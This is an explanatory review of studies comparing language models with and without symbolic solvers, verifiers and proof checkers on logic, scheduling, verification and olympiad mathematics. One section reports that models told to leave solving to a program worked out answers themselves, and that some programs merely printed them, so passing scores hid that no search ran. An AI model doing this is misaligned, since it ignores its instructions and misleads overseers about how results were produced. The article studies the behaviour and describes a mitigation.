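The first model made about a third as many errors as o4-mini while giving almost as many right answers. It was still wrong in 54% of the answers it gave, compared with 76% for o4-mini. A study that reports only a lower error rate can't show whether a checker is better than an instruction to say "I don't know" more often. Researchers would need to compare the two at the same rate of refusal.

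Developers also have to decide what happens when a claim isn't in the knowledge base. If the system treats every missing fact as false, it will reject many true claims, since about a third of the answer entities in Han and colleagues' tests were missing from the graph. If it treats missing facts as unknown, it leaves those claims unchecked, and users may assume that an answer with no warnings passed the check. Amazon's "no data" verdict separates unchecked claims from verified ones, but customers see it only if the company using the service shows it to them.

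Errors in the knowledge base are more dangerous, because the checker will enforce them. Suppose a language model reads that Chile's Congress meets in Valparaíso and adds the triple (Valparaíso, capital of, Chile) to a graph. The checker will then approve "Valparaíso is the capital of Chile" and flag the correct answer as a contradiction. The triple also looks more certain than the sentence it came from, since nothing in it shows that a language model misread a text. If the developers store a link from each triple to its source, a person can trace the mistake and correct it once for every future answer. A language model alone has no single entry to correct.

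## Do symbolic components improve reasoning?

A checker can only reject bad answers, while a solver can produce better ones if a language model states the problem correctly. But language models have become much better at reasoning on their own, so how much a solver helps depends on the model as well as the task.

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that using a symbolic solver raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark and lowered it on another. On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, GPT-4o's accuracy was 28.2% with a chain of thought and 71.7% when it wrote each puzzle as a Python program for a constraint solver. On EntailmentBank, which requires building up to a conclusion from known facts, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 27.4% when it wrote the problem in the logic language Prolog.

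### Explicit rules and unstated knowledge

A ZebraLogic puzzle describes a row of houses, each with a different owner, colour, pet and so on, and gives clues such as "the cat lives next to the red house". With six houses, there are 6! = 720 ways to arrange each feature, so a puzzle with six features has 720⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, possible arrangements.

The puzzle clues are short and complete, so a model can translate them one at a time and leave the search to the solver. The solver tries a value, follows the consequences, and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. Without a solver, GPT-4o tended to rely on step-by-step deduction instead of trial and error. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the harder puzzles alone and 62.1% with the solver. CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, solved 20.0% with the solver.

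EntailmentBank problems need less search but more unstated knowledge. Given that copper conducts electricity and that a wire is made of copper, most people would conclude that the wire conducts electricity. A Prolog program also needs a rule that an object conducts whatever its material conducts. Without that rule, it can't derive the conclusion and treats it as false. The problem about Ana has the same kind of gap, between "works in Paris" and "employee in Paris".

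He and Wang also ran tests on school arithmetic. In GSM-Reversed, the model is given the answer to a word problem and must find one of the inputs. GSM-Hard uses numbers of up to seven digits. The table shows GPT-4o's best result across all solvers, first without and then with a worked example in the prompt.

| Task | Chain of thought | Solver, no example | Solver, one example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
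| GSM-Reversed | 90.3% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| ZebraLogic | 28.2% | 38.1% | 71.7% |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% | not tested |

Most of the gain on ZebraLogic came only when GPT-4o was given an example puzzle translated sentence by sentence. He and Wang did not try such an example on EntailmentBank, so part of the 54-point loss there may be due to badly written Prolog rather than unstated knowledge.

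In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar division across 66 tasks. GPT-4o did best with the solver Z3 on spotting logical fallacies, with Python on sorting words, and with plain text on understanding humour. Most models did better overall in plain text than in any formal language, and the difference was larger on hard tasks. The exception was QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, which did well in every format.

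### Planning and execution

Suppose someone buys three boxes of 12 pens and gives away seven pens. To find how many are left, a model has to plan the calculation, 3 × 12 − 7, and then execute it to get 29. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested planning and execution separately on arithmetic and logic problems in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They had language models write a plan as a program or as logical formulas, and then either answer at once, work through the plan step by step, or hand it to Python or the Z3 solver.

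Sprague and colleagues found that having a model write a plan usually accounted for little of the improvement over a direct answer. Having the model work through the plan helped much more, and running the plan with a tool helped most in most cases. They conclude that a chain of thought approximates a solver poorly but works on any problem. They also pooled 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. On average, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic, but by less than one point on everything else.

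These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Developers have since trained models to work through much longer chains of thought, which should mainly improve execution. If so, adding a solver should now help less.

### The same tests with newer models

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that solvers had almost no advantage left over chain of thought on three standard tests of deduction. They gave each method one attempt, with no repairs or votes. On PrOntoQA, which requires up to five steps of deduction, all four models scored 100% with either method. Each cell in the table gives the chain-of-thought score first and the solver score second.

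| Model | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% / 98.7% | 99.7% / 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.9% / 98.6% | 100% / 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.6% |

In 2023, Pan and colleagues reported gains of about 12 points for GPT-4 on both tests. The difference is partly because their system could repair its formulas, but mainly because the newer models make almost no mistakes that a solver could prevent.

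Wang and colleagues therefore generated harder problems. The solver system and chain of thought were nearly equally accurate on problems that took up to five steps of deduction. The solver system was ahead by 5 percentage points at six to nine steps, 8 points at 10 to 13, and 14 points at 14 to 17. Its accuracy on the longest problems was 76.7% of its accuracy on the shortest, while the figure for chain of thought was 62.2%. If both scored 96% on the shortest problems, they would score about 74% and 60% on the longest.

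The solver system was also less affected by irrelevant information. As Wang and colleagues added rules unrelated to the question, the system's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.7%, while accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 83.0% to 77.0%.

The solver's own deductions are as reliable at 17 steps as at two. Its results got worse because longer problems led to more translation mistakes, such as using different names for the same property. The real gap may be larger than these figures, because Wang and colleagues discarded every generated problem on which a language model disagreed with the solver. This removed some faulty problems, but probably also some that were hard for language models.

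### Larger schedules

In theory, a solver should help most when problems get large. Suppose each of ten meetings could start at any of 20 times. There are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible schedules, but a model only has to write down the meetings, times and constraints for the solver.

In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found that language models often did worse when they wrote a program to solve a problem than when they answered directly. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on ZebraLogic and on planning calendars, trips and meetings in several places. Writing a program gave worse results in 15 of the 24 pairings of model and task according to the paper's abstract, or 16 according to the counts in its text, even though the models could revise their programs up to five times.

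The programs were also less accurate on larger problems. In 10 of the 12 pairings examined, accuracy on the 20% of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the 20% with the fewest. Most of the errors that Amonkar and colleagues examined by hand came from constraints that the model had written incorrectly, such as a meeting with the wrong time. A solver can't detect this kind of mistake, and the model has more chances to make it in larger problems. If a model gets each constraint right 98% of the time, it gets all of them right 82% of the time with ten constraints but only 45% of the time with 40.

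This seems to contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, but their problems were easier to translate. A program generated them from logical formulas, so nearly every sentence corresponded to one formula. The scheduling problems involve opening hours, travel times and minimum durations. In the Python version, the model also had to write its own search procedure, so some failures may be unrelated to solvers. Even so, Python did better than Z3 in 15 of the 24 pairings.

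### Models that solve the problem first

Some language models work out a problem's answer before they write the program meant to solve it. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 outputs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The models were told to describe the problem and leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases they still tried out or eliminated possible values in their chain of thought, and in 77% they reached a complete answer there.

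When the chain of thought had already given an answer, the program usually computed it again, which only wasted effort. If the program did its own search, its answer matched the one in the chain of thought 88% of the time. But 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the chain of thought, and 47 programs simply printed it.

Some programs search for the answer, and others only print one the model has already worked out. When the model's own answer was wrong, 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search still got the right one, while all 19 that printed the model's answer failed. When the model's answer was right, every program that printed it passed the test. A high score therefore doesn't show that a solver did the reasoning, and a user would have to read the program to find out whether one did.

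Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the numbers from the model removed 97% of the solving without lowering accuracy. For example, a model can write a program that finds a meeting of length L for people with given lists of busy times, and the program receives the actual length and lists only when it runs. These models can therefore formalize a problem without solving it first, and a developer can hide the numbers to make sure that the program does the search.

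### Choosing a solver, and smaller models

A weaker model has more to gain from a solver, but it is also more likely to write input the solver can't use. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies the type of problem and chooses one of four solvers. With GPT-4o, it chose correctly 98.0% of the time and got 92.1% of answers right on a mixture of five datasets. GPT-4o without solvers got at most 75.1%, even with a hint about the type of reasoning.

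The solvers helped on ProofWriter, where accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 60.3% for the best result without a solver. They didn't help on FOLIO, which uses more varied language. Accuracy there was 69.1%, and the best result without a solver was 76.0%. The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 are harder to trust, because without a solver or a hint it scored 7.8% on PrOntoQA's true-or-false questions, where guessing would give about 50%. The scoring program may not have recognised the format of many of its answers.

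Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got only 8.0% to 26.2% right with the solvers, mostly because they wrote invalid formulas. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 5,000 examples with formalizations written by GPT-4o. This raised the scores to between 41.0% and 59.6%, but only Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B then did better with solvers than it had without them.

In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) had more success with an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which can run on a home computer. They gave it a very simple formal language to write in. For example, before(x, y) puts x before y, and position(x, 3) puts x third. On 120 ordering problems, the system got 98.3% right with one call to the model. Asking the model five times in ordinary language and taking the most common answer got 70.0%. On 120 harder problems adapted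 from a public benchmark, the scores were 93.3% and 28.3%, respectively.

The simple language may explain why a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded where larger ones failed, but Qwen3 is also newer than the models Xu and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B could already write ordinary first-order logic well enough to score over 90% on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, counting only the formulas that ran. So newer training probably explains part of the difference.

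Ramírez and Alvarez also found that Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning did badly when the rules applied to whole types of items, and that on some tasks the best choice was to ask the model once and accept its answer. A solver saves computation only if translating and checking the problem takes less computation than generating the extra answers it replaces.

### Suggestions from a solver

A symbolic component can also suggest parts of a solution. Software verification gives a good example. Suppose a program starts with i = 0 and s = 0, then repeats "add 2 to s and 1 to i" for as long as i is less than n, where n is a positive whole number. An engineer wants to prove that s ends up as 2n. The usual method is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and that every pass keeps true. Here, the invariant is

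s = 2i and i ≤ n

The loop stops when i reaches n, so s must then be 2n. An invariant like this is easy to check, but no algorithm can find one for every program.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) had a program build simple candidates by comparing pairs of variables and constants. A verifier kept the candidates it could prove. If the problem was still unsolved, a language model received those candidates as hints. The verifier alone solved 114 of 499 problems, and adding the symbolic candidates solved another 75 without a language model.

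These candidates helped stronger language models less. With them, Llama-3.1-8B solved a net 36 more problems, Qwen2.5-7B 22, and GPT-OSS-20B 15. GPT-OSS-120B had no net gain because it could find the same candidates itself.

With hints, the total number of problems solved rose from 307 to 342 for Llama and from 428 to 431 for GPT-OSS-120B. Pirzada and colleagues reported the best of three runs with hints but ran the version without hints only once. The average with hints was 336 for Llama and 429 for GPT-OSS-120B, so Llama's gain is closer to 29 problems and GPT-OSS-120B's is no larger than the variation between runs.

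Only the symbolic suggestions became redundant. Both versions used the verifier to check every invariant that a model proposed, so the experiment didn't measure how well GPT-OSS-120B would do without the verifier.

### Mathematical tools in 2026

Snopov and Magai tested newer and stronger models in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (July 2026). They reported results for 15 systems on 133 problems from recent mathematical research, with and without SageMath, a program that does exact algebra and other calculations.

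| Model | Without SageMath | With SageMath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.1% | 48.9% |

Every system improved with the tool. Models with downloadable weights gained 15.3 points on average, compared with 6.5 for closed models. But a low score without tools didn't guarantee a large gain. Grok 4.3 scored 39.1% without tools and gained only 3.8 points. Kimi made 1,421 tool calls but gained only 1.5 points, equivalent to solving two more problems. Both models often used the tool incorrectly.

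These gains may overstate how much SageMath helps with mathematics in general, since Snopov and Magai selected problems that suited it. The systems also used 4.5 to 99 times as many tokens with the tool, so some of the improvement may have come from working longer on each problem, which the systems without tools had no comparable opportunity to do.

The best models gained 7.5 points, far less than the 43 points GPT-4o gained on ZebraLogic. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the gain has continued to shrink.

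### Olympiad geometry

The role of symbolic components in mathematics has changed quickly. In AlphaGeometry, introduced in early 2024, a language model suggests points or lines to add to a geometry problem, and a symbolic engine uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from them. Many proofs need such additions. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, one can join the top corner to the midpoint of the base, which gives two matching triangles. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

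The engine solved 15 problems with suggestions from GPT-4, and 21 with suggestions from a language model trained only on the 9 million examples that involved extra constructions. The full system, whose model had first trained on 100 million synthetic proofs, solved ten more problems than the GPT-4 version. The engine did the deduction in every version, so this gain came from the model's specialised training.

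Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, then showed that AlphaGeometry had been compared with too weak a symbolic rival. Wu's method, from the 1970s, turns geometry into algebra. To prove that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle, put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third corner at (x, y), so that x² + y² = 1. The two sides that meet there are perpendicular if

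(x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0

The left side equals x² + y² − 1, which is zero, so the angle is right.

Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten problems, but Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it on a laptop, even though they could not enter four of the problems into their software. Combining it with AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, without a neural network, raised the total to 21. Adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry system brought the total to 27, slightly above the average gold medallist's 25.9. The neural network still helped, but a fair comparison reduced AlphaGeometry's lead over purely symbolic methods to four problems.

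Wu's method also shows that a symbolic proof may not be readable. The example above takes one line, but an olympiad problem can produce enormous polynomials. A student would learn almost nothing about the geometry from such a proof, even though a computer can check every step.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while the original AlphaGeometry solved 54% of the same problems. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 was used with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean. Together they scored one point below the gold-medal threshold. However, human experts had translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

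A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). Each solved five problems with full marks, without a geometry engine or a person to translate the problems into formal language.

### Finding, certifying and explaining

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the following day. The Lean version verified a proof that had already been found, whereas AlphaProof searched for its proofs in Lean from the start.

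A small example shows how finding, certifying and explaining an answer differ. To find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, someone might try one divisor after another until 83 works. To certify the answer, they only have to multiply 83 by 97. The reason the number splits this way, which neither step reveals, is that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

Lean certifies the proof, but a reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture. A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without showing a mathematician the main idea, and it doesn't describe how the model found the proof.

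Language models can also give right answers with bad explanations. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of syllogisms, arguments such as "all A are B, and all B are C, so all A are C". When long strings of random symbols replaced the words, GPT-5 judged every argument correctly, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. This supports scoring explanations separately from answers, but one model's mistakes don't establish the limit on all data-driven machine learning that the paper's title claims.

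### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build expert knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did much better. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, and expects built-in knowledge to hold progress back in the long run.

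Olympiad mathematics fits this pattern well. AlphaGeometry relied on human-written deduction rules for geometry, and the next year general language models reached gold-medal level across the whole contest. GPT-OSS-120B's ability to find its own loop invariants also fits the pattern.

But Sutton's argument is against building in human knowledge, not against using symbols. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through explicit positions and legal moves, and Sutton counts it as a success for general methods. A constraint solver has no built-in knowledge of a puzzle's subject matter, and it can solve larger puzzles with more computing power. The argument is a much stronger objection to hand-written ontologies and expert rules than to solvers and proof checkers.

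Defenders of symbolic methods reply that the strongest systems still use them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both did better with SageMath. Symbolic programs also help to train models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* credits the growth of formal provers largely to symbolic checking, which let developers generate huge sets of reliable training examples. *SAT-RL* (2026) also uses symbolic solvers to train language models in logical reasoning. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) argues that tools can give guarantees that language models lack, but warns that one bad choice of tool can spoil every later step.

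*Position* lists three ways a model can misuse a solver. It can answer without calling the solver, send it the wrong problem, or ignore its result. The paper proposes having ordinary software decide when the solver runs and treat its output as final. This would prevent the first and third faults, but if the model sent the solver the wrong problem, the software would accept the answer to that problem as final.

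The reply shows that symbolic tools are useful, but not that finding answers will always require them. The gold-medal proofs written in ordinary language are evidence against that stronger claim. The results so far support Sutton's view of hand-built rules for finding solutions, but they do not show how much general-purpose solvers will add on problems too large for the best current models.

A proof checker is just as useful for certifying a model's proofs whether or not symbolic components helped the model find them. If a model gets 999 of 1,000 proofs right, its user still doesn't know which one is wrong. A proof checker can identify it, provided that someone has stated the theorems correctly.
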